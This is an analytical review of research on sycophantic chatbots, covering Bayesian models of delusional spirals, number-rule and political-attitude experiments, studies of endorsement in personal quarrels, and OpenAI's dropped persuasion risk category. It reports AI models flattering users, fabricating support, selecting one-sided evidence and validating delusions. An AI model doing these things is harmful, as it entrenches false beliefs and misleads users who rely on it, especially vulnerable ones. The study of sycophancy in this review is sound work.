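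Suppose a message supporting a claim appears three times in five when the claim is true and twice in five when it is false. Each such message multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. One message is weak evidence and moves a user from 50% to only 60%. But after five messages the odds are about 7.6 to 1, or 88%, and after twelve they are about 130 to 1, or just over 99%.

The calculation works only if the messages depend on whether the claim is true. A chatbot that always agrees does so whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds never move. If a user suspects that half the replies agree regardless and the other half report the evidence honestly, the chance of agreement is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, and each agreeing message multiplies the odds by about 1.14.

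| Confirming messages | User who takes every reply as honest evidence | User who thinks half the replies agree regardless | User who knows every reply agrees regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 66% | 50% |
| 12 | 99% | 83% | 50% |

All three users read the same messages and reason correctly. They reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs about the chatbot.

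### A simulated conversation, round by round

The likelihoods of three-fifths and two-fifths come from Chandra and colleagues, who simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers. Their example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulations the true answer is "safe". Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
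2. The chatbot looks up two facts, such as a study's findings and a news story about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a three-in-five chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is replying impartially, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is replying sycophantically, it picks whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just stated.
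4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all. A fabricating chatbot could misreport a fact to support the user, whereas a factual one could only choose which of the two true facts to mention. They also compared a naive user, who assumes every reply is impartial, with an informed user, who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. The informed user treats every rate as equally likely at first and revises her estimate as she goes.

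Every user started with 50% confidence in the false answer, and the conversations lasted 100 rounds. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted a delusional spiral whenever the user's confidence reached 99%.

| | Fabricating chatbot | Factual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals become more common as sycophancy rises, and happen in half of conversations when every reply is sycophantic | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot even when one reply in ten is sycophantic |
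| Informed user | Far fewer spirals, though more than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic | Also far fewer than for naive users, but more than with an impartial chatbot once 20% of replies are sycophantic |

The rate is one half because a chatbot that invents support for everything the user says gives her no information about vaccines. She becomes certain of whichever opinion gets ahead early on, and half the time that opinion is false.

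False information could cause some of these spirals without sycophancy. To check, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, ignoring the user's opinion. It also misled some naive users, but at every rate of fabrication it misled significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

Under the same settings, sticking to facts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Consider a naive user who is already convinced that vaccines are dangerous and says so every round. An impartial reply supports her 40% of the time. A sycophantic but factual reply supports her unless both facts point the other way, so it supports her 64% of the time. A fabricated reply always supports her. She will hear more support than correction if the chatbot fabricates and more than about 17% of its replies are sycophantic, or if it sticks to facts and more than about 42% are.

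Chandra and colleagues put the real rate of sycophancy at roughly 50% to 70%, based on SycEval, which tests answers under rebuttal. That may be too high for this purpose. According to Batista and Griffiths, the same benchmark found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

### Why knowing about sycophancy doesn't fully protect the user

The informed user can explain a run of agreement in two ways: she is right, or the chatbot is sycophantic. Early in a conversation she can't tell which, and by chance she sometimes settles on the wrong explanation. If a fabricating chatbot agrees nearly all the time, she can tell it is sycophantic, so her spirals become less common once 60% or more of its replies are sycophantic. The factual chatbot misled informed users more often than the fabricating one did, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this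 is because sycophancy is harder to detect when a chatbot selects facts than when it invents them.

True facts also remain useful evidence when the user knows that the chatbot selected them. If a factual chatbot always picks the better of two facts for her side, a supporting fact should multiply her odds by about 1.3 instead of 1.5. An opposing fact should divide them by 2.25, because the chatbot would have mentioned a supporting fact if it had found one. The office worker could reason the same way about reply 4. Two supporting details from several months of emails are very weak evidence if the chatbot was looking for support, since it could probably have found two whatever the manager intended.

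The paper's title is a little misleading about ideal reasoners. Only the naive user, who reasons perfectly from a false premise about the chatbot, has high spiral rates. The informed user's rates are at most around 1 or 2%, for a mathematical reason. If someone starts at 50% and her assumptions are right, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she thought possible. Sycophancy can make such mistakes more common with some chatbots than with others, but it can't make them common overall for a user like her.

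Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when a product has a billion users. They also note that Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling. Real users may therefore be more like the naive user than the informed one, even after they notice the problem.

### A spiral with no destination

Chandra and colleagues point out that their chatbot only supports what the user said in each round and has no goal of convincing her of either answer. A firm belief forms through the exchange, though no one planned it. If she had voiced the opposite opinion in the first few rounds, the same chatbot might have led her to the opposite belief.

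This is the clearest demonstration that a chatbot can make users nearly certain without having a target position. Under the reinforcement-based definition, it has persuaded users whether they become surer of the truth or of a falsehood, but under the goal-based definition it has apparently persuaded none of them.

But the rule for sycophantic replies complicates that verdict, because the chatbot chooses the message that will make the user believe most strongly in what she has just said. That is a goal about her belief, even if the goal can change from one round to the next. The simulated chatbot is therefore close to the hard case for the goal-based definition, in which an operator tells a chatbot to strengthen whatever each user already thinks.

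A chatbot that only chose the fact she would most like to hear would probably send the same messages and produce the same simulation results. So the results don't depend on giving the chatbot a goal about what she believes, but they also can't show that a real chatbot lacks one.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's predicament to a result in economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* whether someone can gain by choosing what a perfectly rational listener learns, even if the listener knows exactly what that person is doing. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

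Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so the judge convicts all 60, including the 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation was designed and still has no better option, given the evidence.

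The investigation hasn't changed the judge's average belief. In 60 cases the judge thinks guilt is 50% likely and in 40 cases the judge is sure of innocence, so the average is still 30%. Bayes' rule requires this average to equal the starting belief, but the prosecutor can choose how the individual beliefs spread around it. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts whenever the belief reaches a threshold, and a belief far below the threshold is no worse for the prosecutor than one just below it.

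The analogy holds in one respect, since knowing about a source's strategy does not fully protect against it. A chatbot that selects evidence can likewise make some users more likely to cross a threshold, such as the confidence at which they would cancel a vaccination. The analogy fails in two other respects. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that the prosecutor must report its result in full. But a fabricating chatbot reports falsely, a factual one withholds the less welcome fact, and the user doesn't know how often either happens.

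The prosecutor also wants one particular verdict, while the simulated chatbot has no preference between the two answers. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a sender who wants to change what the receiver does, so their use of "persuasion" fits the goal-based definition. Their result doesn't support calling a sycophant a persuader.

### The average stays put while individuals grow surer

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a problem of biased samples. A user has several hypotheses about a pattern in the world and tells the chatbot one of them, chosen in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the world, and over many examples she would approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot instead generates an example she would expect to see if her stated hypothesis were true. She mistakes it for evidence from the world and updates her beliefs.

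They prove that the user's average belief after the reply is the same as before it. To illustrate this with the earlier likelihoods, suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim.

- She states the claim 60% of the time, and the chatbot's example then favours it three times in five. That accounts for 36% of conversations.
- She states the opposite 40% of the time, and the example then favours the claim only twice in five, which accounts for another 16%.
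- So an example favouring the claim appears in 52% of conversations and raises her belief to 69.2%. In the other 48%, her belief falls to 50%.
- The average is 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50%, which is 60%.

The chatbot's examples only reflect the user's own uncertainty, so they can't change the average belief across users. Each user's belief still changes, and over more rounds she becomes more certain of either the claim or its opposite. If this user continued indefinitely, she would have a 60% chance of becoming sure of the claim and a 40% chance of becoming sure of the opposite.

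The exact result depends on the chatbot drawing examples as the hypothesis predicts, including some that happen to count against it. Chandra and colleagues' fabricating chatbot always supports what the user says. If it were fully sycophantic, it would move a naive user who started at 60% to an average of 61.5% after one reply, pushing people further in the direction they already leaned.

Both kinds of chatbot make persuasion harder to measure, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose 100 employees are each 60% sure that their manager wants them out, and another 100 are each 60% sure that theirs doesn't. After talking to a chatbot, everyone is 90% sure of the view they started with.

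| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the manager wants them out, first group | 60% | 90% |
| Belief that the manager wants them out, second group | 40% | 10% |
| Average belief across both groups | 50% | 50% |
| Average confidence in their own view | 60% | 90% |

A researcher who looked only at average belief would conclude that the chatbot had no effect, even though it had changed the beliefs of all 200 people. The effect appears only if the researcher measures how far each person moved towards the side they already favoured.

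### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as that the numbers go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence between rounds.

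The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbot versions. One version gave sequences that fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "goes up by two". Another gave sequences that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. Both kinds of sequence also fitted the true rule. A third gave random sequences of even numbers from a list, and a fourth was the default model, with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

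| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default model became slightly more confident, though hardly any of them found the rule. People who saw random sequences found it five times as often and lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because about 70% of them still had the rule wrong. The default model's responses contained nothing false about the rule, but its examples seldom gave people a reason to reconsider.

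The results on confidence are stronger than some of those on discovery. In the central planned comparison, discovery rates differed by 5.7 percentage points between sequences chosen to fit a guess and sequences chosen to break it, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The default model did worse than the guess-breaking one, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. The large gap between the default model and random sequences is convincing, although Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned that comparison.

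They also describe the default model as equivalent to the model that always fitted the guess. But their test would have counted any difference in discovery rates below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and that margin is about twice the default model's discovery rate.

People also dropped out unevenly. A final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of those who saw random sequences but only 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot kept confirming. If confused or discouraged people were more likely to leave, the remaining groups might not be comparable. But dropout on that scale couldn't explain the main gap in discovery. Even if another 16% of the random group had stayed and all failed, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

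The experiment is less informative about agreement alone. A sequence that fits someone's guess is true but selected evidence, so this chatbot resembles reply 4 more than reply 2. The fifth version was closer to reply 2 because it had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically but none about the sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, but none of the planned pairwise comparisons included this version.

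### Do people take agreement as independent evidence?

Both models simplify their users, who cannot consult friends or newspapers, never lose interest, and make no arithmetic errors. Neither group of researchers fitted its model to real conversations, though Mehta and colleagues later did this with their own. The most important assumption is that users treat the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence. Without that assumption, the twelve messages that raise a user's confidence to 99% would leave it at 50%.

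A user can make this mistake by overlooking that the chatbot chose its evidence to suit her, or by counting the same evidence more than once. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term "persuasion bias" for a failure to allow for repetition in the information people receive. If a chatbot mentions the office worker's cancelled meetings in twelve replies, she has still learned about them only once, so she should multiply her odds only once.

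Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers a model in which users do allow for sycophancy. Suppose one person thinks a used car is worth £4,000 and another thinks £6,000. The chatbot has some real information about the price but shades its estimate by £500 in the direction each person already leans. Each person then gives their own view and the chatbot's equal weight. If both expect the shading, they correct for it and end up £1,000 apart instead of £2,000. If neither expects it, they end up £1,500 apart, still closer than before. They would move further apart only if the unexpected shading exceeded £1,000, half the original gap.

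This model differs from the others mainly in that its chatbot always passes on some information about the world. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the prediction with 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or how much to share with a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or decided without one.

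The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic and raised 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected people to move apart. When the experimenters instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the convergence mostly disappeared, but people still didn't end up significantly further apart than those who had no chat.

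This is good evidence against the assumption that people generally take a chatbot's support at face value. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less often, as they would if experience had taught them to discount agreement. But the added sycophancy did affect people's choices, so they apparently didn't discount it entirely. The conversations were also far shorter than those in which people have spiralled.

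A chatbot can also raise people's confidence without making their choices diverge. In decisions with no correct answer, people felt surer of their choice after talking to the ordinary chatbot, by about 0.12 standard deviations, and surer still after talking to the more sycophantic one, by about 0.19. Under the reinforcement-based definition, that extra certainty matters even if the choices barely changed. Some of it may have been warranted, since the ordinary chatbot's users also made more accurate decisions when there was a correct answer.

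Telling people about sycophancy is a more direct way to test whether informed users resist it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner, but they were not significantly less convinced that they had been in the right.

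The study can't rule out that the warning reduced conviction by up to 0.19 standard deviations, which is more than the smallest effect the researchers had decided would matter. The warning also said only that the chatbot may agree, so users had to guess how often, like the informed user in the simulations. But Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation, which neither Bayesian model allows for. Sycophancy may influence people through how understood and cared for they feel instead of through what they take to be evidence, and the warning had no detectable effect on those feelings.

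## Whether praise or one-sided evidence changes minds: experiments with people

The warning-label study raised the possibility that sycophancy works by making people feel understood. If it does, reply 2 should affect the office worker about as much as reply 4, because both tell her she is right about her manager and reply 4 only adds two facts from her emails. If the evidence is what changes her mind, reply 4 should affect her much more. This matters to the dispute over persuasion because persuaders ordinarily offer reasons.

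### Political conversations with and without facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In three experiments, 3,285 people rated their support for a policy and their certainty before and after short conversations with chatbots, mostly about politics. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to validate and affirm the participant's view, and the disagreeable one to question that view and open the participant up to other views. The first experiment was about gun control, and the second about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The table follows Hedrih's (2026) account in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

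| Experiment | People | Models | Chatbots compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | GPT-4o | Sycophantic, disagreeable, unprompted, and a control that talked about cats and dogs |
| 2 | 1,019 | GPT-5 | The same four |
| 3 | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | No unprompted chatbot; the sycophantic and disagreeable ones each came in a version that gave facts and a version that didn't |

The effects were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control conversation did and also lowered certainty. AI arguing for an assigned position has moved opinions by about 13 points, although people who already favour a side have less room to move further towards it.

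The unprompted GPT-4o didn't significantly increase the extremity of people's views, which the researchers hadn't expected. So these experiments are better evidence of what a chatbot can do when told to be sycophantic than of what it does in ordinary use.

The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy was responsible. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots gave no facts, there was no such difference. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts caused the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If so, reply 4 would change the office worker's mind and reply 2 would mainly please her.

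That is probably the best reading of the results, but it goes a little beyond them. The two fact-giving chatbots moved people in opposite directions, so some of the gap may come from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate. In the figures Iyer reports, the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots ended up about five points apart on extremity, and the disagreeable one accounts for nearly half of that. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that facts matter than it does that supporting facts entrench people.

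Agreement alone could also have had an effect too small to detect, even though the chatbots without facts showed no difference. The effects were small to begin with, and each group had fewer than 300 people if the groups were about equal in size. Finding a difference between one pair of chatbots but not the other also doesn't establish that the two differences are unequal.

Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which may help explain why selected facts were effective. Someone who thinks a source is impartial will treat its facts as a fair sample, which is the mistake the naive user makes in the Bayesian simulations.

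After talking to sycophantic chatbots, people rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This result fits less neatly with the split between facts and validation, which concerns political attitudes. Praise may well be able to change what people believe about themselves, because a compliment gives them information about themselves and not about an issue such as gun control.

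### Quarrels and the missing other side

The office worker's question is about another person's conduct, so it is more like a quarrel than a policy debate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 11,587 prompts in which users described things they had done or might do. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

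They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an endorsing reply than after a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

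| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are much larger than the political ones, even in the live conversations. People's writing changed too. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

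This result is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that facts are what change minds, because the endorsing replies did more than take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found that they were significantly less likely than disapproving replies to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. In a quarrel, that perspective is most of the evidence against the user. A reply that endorses the user and omits it is closer to reply 4, which leaves out the facts that favour the manager, than to reply 2.

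The analysis was exploratory, however, and the researchers didn't vary the omission separately from the verdict. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need one reply that describes the other person's side fairly and concludes with "you were right", and another that omits that side and gives no verdict. Until someone runs that experiment, the results are compatible with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

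The study had no neutral chatbot, so the one-point gap in the live conversations could come from endorsement raising people's conviction, disapproval lowering it, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Reply 1 takes no position and seemed the only harmless answer of the six, but it could still make the office worker surer if she hears "that sounds like a stressful thing to carry around" as "yes, your manager is treating you badly".

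Two further results suggest that warmth wasn't responsible. The warm replies, which sounded informal and emotional, affected people's judgements no more than the machine-like ones did. Endorsement also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Both results fit the view that people treated the reply as an outside opinion on the case. They don't rule out an effect of compliments, though, because a warm tone isn't the same as praise.

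If so, the line between agreement and evidence is less sharp than the contrast between replies 2 and 4 implies. A verdict from someone who seems impartial is itself a reason to believe something. People already know that millions agree with them on gun control, so one more voice adds little. But they may have no outside opinion on whether they treated a friend badly until the chatbot gives one. So bare agreement might persuade people more on private matters than on politics, though neither study tests this.

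The office worker may also respond differently from the people in the political experiments because both facts in reply 4 come from emails she has already read, whereas a chatbot discussing gun control can bring in facts the user has never heard. Reply 4 can affect her only by changing which facts from the emails she dwells on and by implying that a careful reader would pick out the same ones.

### Arguments, agreement and flattery

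In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, an ordinary chatbot argued mostly for each person's own side, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. This appears to challenge all of the above, because if one-sided evidence entrenches people, they should have moved apart.

The detailed results fit the distinction between praise and one-sided evidence better than the headline result does. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model rate each conversation on the share of arguments that supported the person's leaning, how much the chatbot agreed, and how much it flattered. Higher ratings on all three were associated with less convergence, but the share of supporting arguments was the strongest predictor and flattery the weakest.

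A more sycophantic version of the chatbot had instructions to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". This raised its share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%. Across the 30 kinds of decision, each extra percentage point was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence, so a 15-point rise would predict a loss of about 0.17, close to the actual loss of 0.18. The slant in the arguments could therefore account for nearly all of the change, although the match isn't independent confirmation because the researchers estimated the rate from both versions together.

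A larger share of supporting arguments in the chatbot's first reply also went with less convergence. Participants couldn't have influenced that reply, because it answered a standard opening message. The researchers rated it because a user who keeps defending a choice will draw out more support for it, so the slant in later replies might have resulted from people's stubbornness.

This evidence is still correlational. The instruction to be more sycophantic increased agreement, flattery and supporting arguments together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. A rating of "flattery" may also be a rougher measure than a count of arguments, and would then predict less even if flattery mattered just as much.

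Unlike the political experiment, this one shows that the degree of one-sidedness matters. The ordinary chatbot put 62% of its arguments on the user's side, so it still gave people a fair number of reasons to reconsider, and supporting and opposing arguments seemed to carry about equal weight. People's views also converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts. Facts on their own seem to bring people's views together, and one-sided selection works against that. Reply 4 is an extreme case because everything it cites supports one side. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that sycophancy may entrench people more on subjects tied to their identity, such as politics, than in the economic decisions they studied.

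### Adding confidence or failing to remove it

A smaller study suggests that sycophancy may often work by leaving people's views unchanged. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One was the ordinary model, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change.

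People changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to. But those who talked to the objective chatbot were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of sycophancy on opinions. Still, the results resemble those of the first political experiment, in which the ordinary chatbot had no clear effect on extremity and the disagreeable one reduced it.

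Suppose the office worker starts out 60% confident and reply 2 leaves her there, but an honest adviser would have lowered her confidence to 45% by pointing out the pay rise and the team-wide cancellations. She is worse off than she would have been with honest advice, but nobody has persuaded her. The goal-based definition doesn't cover this case because nobody chose a conclusion for her, and the reinforcement-based definition doesn't because her belief is no stronger than it was. Some of the harm attributed to sycophantic persuasion may be of this kind. An experiment can detect this harm only by comparing the sycophantic chatbot with both an honest chatbot and no conversation about the subject.

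### What praise might do instead

Even if praise does little to change beliefs directly, it could give other influences more time to change them. In the Bayesian example, a trusting user was far more certain after five supporting messages than after one. If compliments keep her talking for the other four, they contribute to most of the increase in her certainty, even though they aren't evidence.

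Participants in the political experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more likely to say they would return. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how such cases might develop, reports that among users with delusions, longer conversations tended to follow messages in which the chatbot endorsed the delusion or attributed grand significance to it. This correlation doesn't establish that the messages prolonged the conversations, because someone absorbed in a delusion would probably both draw out such messages and keep talking.

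But more praise doesn't always make a chatbot more appealing. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Naveed and Fain's participants found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate the two sycophantic ones significantly above the ordinary model. People seem to dislike being challenged by a chatbot more than they like extra flattery from it.

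Sun and Wang (2025) varied a chatbot's friendliness and sycophancy separately in an experiment with 224 people. When the chatbot was already friendly, adapting its answers to the user's views made it seem less authentic, and people trusted it less. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study, agreement without flattery raised trust, while attitudes towards self-driving cars hardly changed. So here too, the chatbot's manner affected people's opinion of the chatbot more than their views on the subject.

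Agreement and praise also seem to be separable inside the models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity can increase one without increasing the other. A developer could therefore remove the compliments and leave the selective agreement. If the experiments above are right, such a chatbot would sound more sober but be just as likely to entrench its users, and they might trust it more. Researchers could also use the technique to test the effect of praise on people more cleanly, by changing how much a chatbot praises while keeping its arguments the same.

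### Where this leaves replies 2, 3 and 4

If selected evidence accounts for most of the effect on people's views, reply 4 affects the office worker much as an argument from someone trying to convince her would, by giving her reasons to weigh. In the experiments with assigned positions, AI's advantage over people also seemed to come from making more claims. In the number-rule experiment, examples chosen to fit people's guesses left them overconfident without telling them anything false.

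This somewhat weakens the case for the goal-based view. Its defenders can still say that reply 4 isn't persuasion because nobody chose the conclusion, but they can't also claim that sycophancy is mere flattery and works differently from argument.

The reinforcement-based view also has a problem. If bare agreement has little effect, reply 2 usually won't count as persuasion under that definition, and neither will much of what researchers measure as sycophancy. A supporter can accept this, but then a chatbot's rate of agreement is a poor measure of how much it persuades. The share of relevant evidence it leaves out would probably be a better measure.

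Praise is harder to classify. Telling the office worker that she is perceptive gives her no reason to think that her manager wants her out, so it looks like a way of winning trust, as when a salesman buys a customer lunch. But praise might also raise her opinion of her own judgement, as the results on self-ratings suggest it could, and she may then put more weight on her suspicion because it is hers. None of these experiments tested whether praise increases confidence in a separate belief in this way.

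They didn't isolate reply 3 either. Its "There's no doubt about it" adds certainty but no facts or praise. People who think the chatbot is objective might take its certainty as a sign of strong evidence, and reply 3 would then work more like reply 4 than reply 2. An experiment could test this by having a chatbot agree without giving facts, tentatively with some people and emphatically with others.

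### Longer use and vulnerable users

Most of these conversations lasted a few minutes, while the people in the delusion cases talked to chatbots for weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (2026). They compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, to separate the effect of affirmation from that of being challenged. They found that the sycophantic chatbot gave people immediate emotional support and changed how they approached their closest relationships. If users come to find other people more tiring, which is the effect named in the title, they may also hear fewer of the objections a friend would raise. But that would change whom people talk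 to, and it doesn't show whether affirmation strengthened any particular belief.

The effect of repeated bare agreement is another gap in the evidence. One "I think you're right" may have an effect too small to measure, but a user who hears it every evening for a month might forget where their confidence came from, or keep restating the belief until they hold it more firmly. Or they might learn to ignore the agreement, as Conlon and Schwardmann's more frequent AI users seem to have done. To find out, researchers would need to have people use the chatbot version that offers no facts for weeks, and measure their certainty along the way.

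Cheng and colleagues found their effects across ages, genders, personalities and attitudes to AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. But their participants came from the general population, so we can infer little from the results about people with psychosis or people who have become isolated. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that feeling understood may be enough to make these users rely on the chatbot's judgement, whatever it is validating. If that is right, the distinction between facts and validation might not hold for the people most at risk, and reply 2 could be as dangerous to them as reply 4.

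## What limits on persuasion would catch under each definition

If selected facts change minds more than bare agreement does, a limit on AI persuasion might sensibly catch reply 4 but not reply 2. Most existing limits would catch neither, because they are mainly meant to stop someone using a chatbot to push others towards a conclusion, as the recruitment firm does in reply 6.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

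In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, and models acting autonomously. It described the risk as convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, and set four risk levels by comparing a model's output with human persuasion.

| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as |
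|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Something that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI committed to releasing only models that stayed at medium or below after it had applied its safeguards. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, and OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce it for almost nothing. The scale suits persuasion with a conclusion fixed in advance, such as an op-ed. Reply 2 has no conclusion until the office worker supplies one, so it is hard to place on the scale.

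Today's models must be at the medium level or above, because AI has out-argued professional canvassers and elite debaters. It is harder to say whether any has reached the high level, because it isn't obvious how to test a model against a country-wide change agent.

OpenAI dropped its persuasion category on 15 April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle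 persuasion through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to people such as children or those who know little about AI. But a safety researcher who asked not to be named found the change reasonable, because persuasion is difficult to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a weapons attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness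 Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

Radsch's objection comes closest to sycophancy, because it concerns harm to one person rather than to an election. Nine days after the change, OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The old category probably wouldn't have stopped the update, because nobody had asked the model to argue for anything, and a test of how well it could argue wouldn't be expected to detect its tendency to agree. The Model Spec did discourage sycophancy, so on paper OpenAI had moved persuasion closer to the relevant rule, but its release process didn't test for sycophancy.

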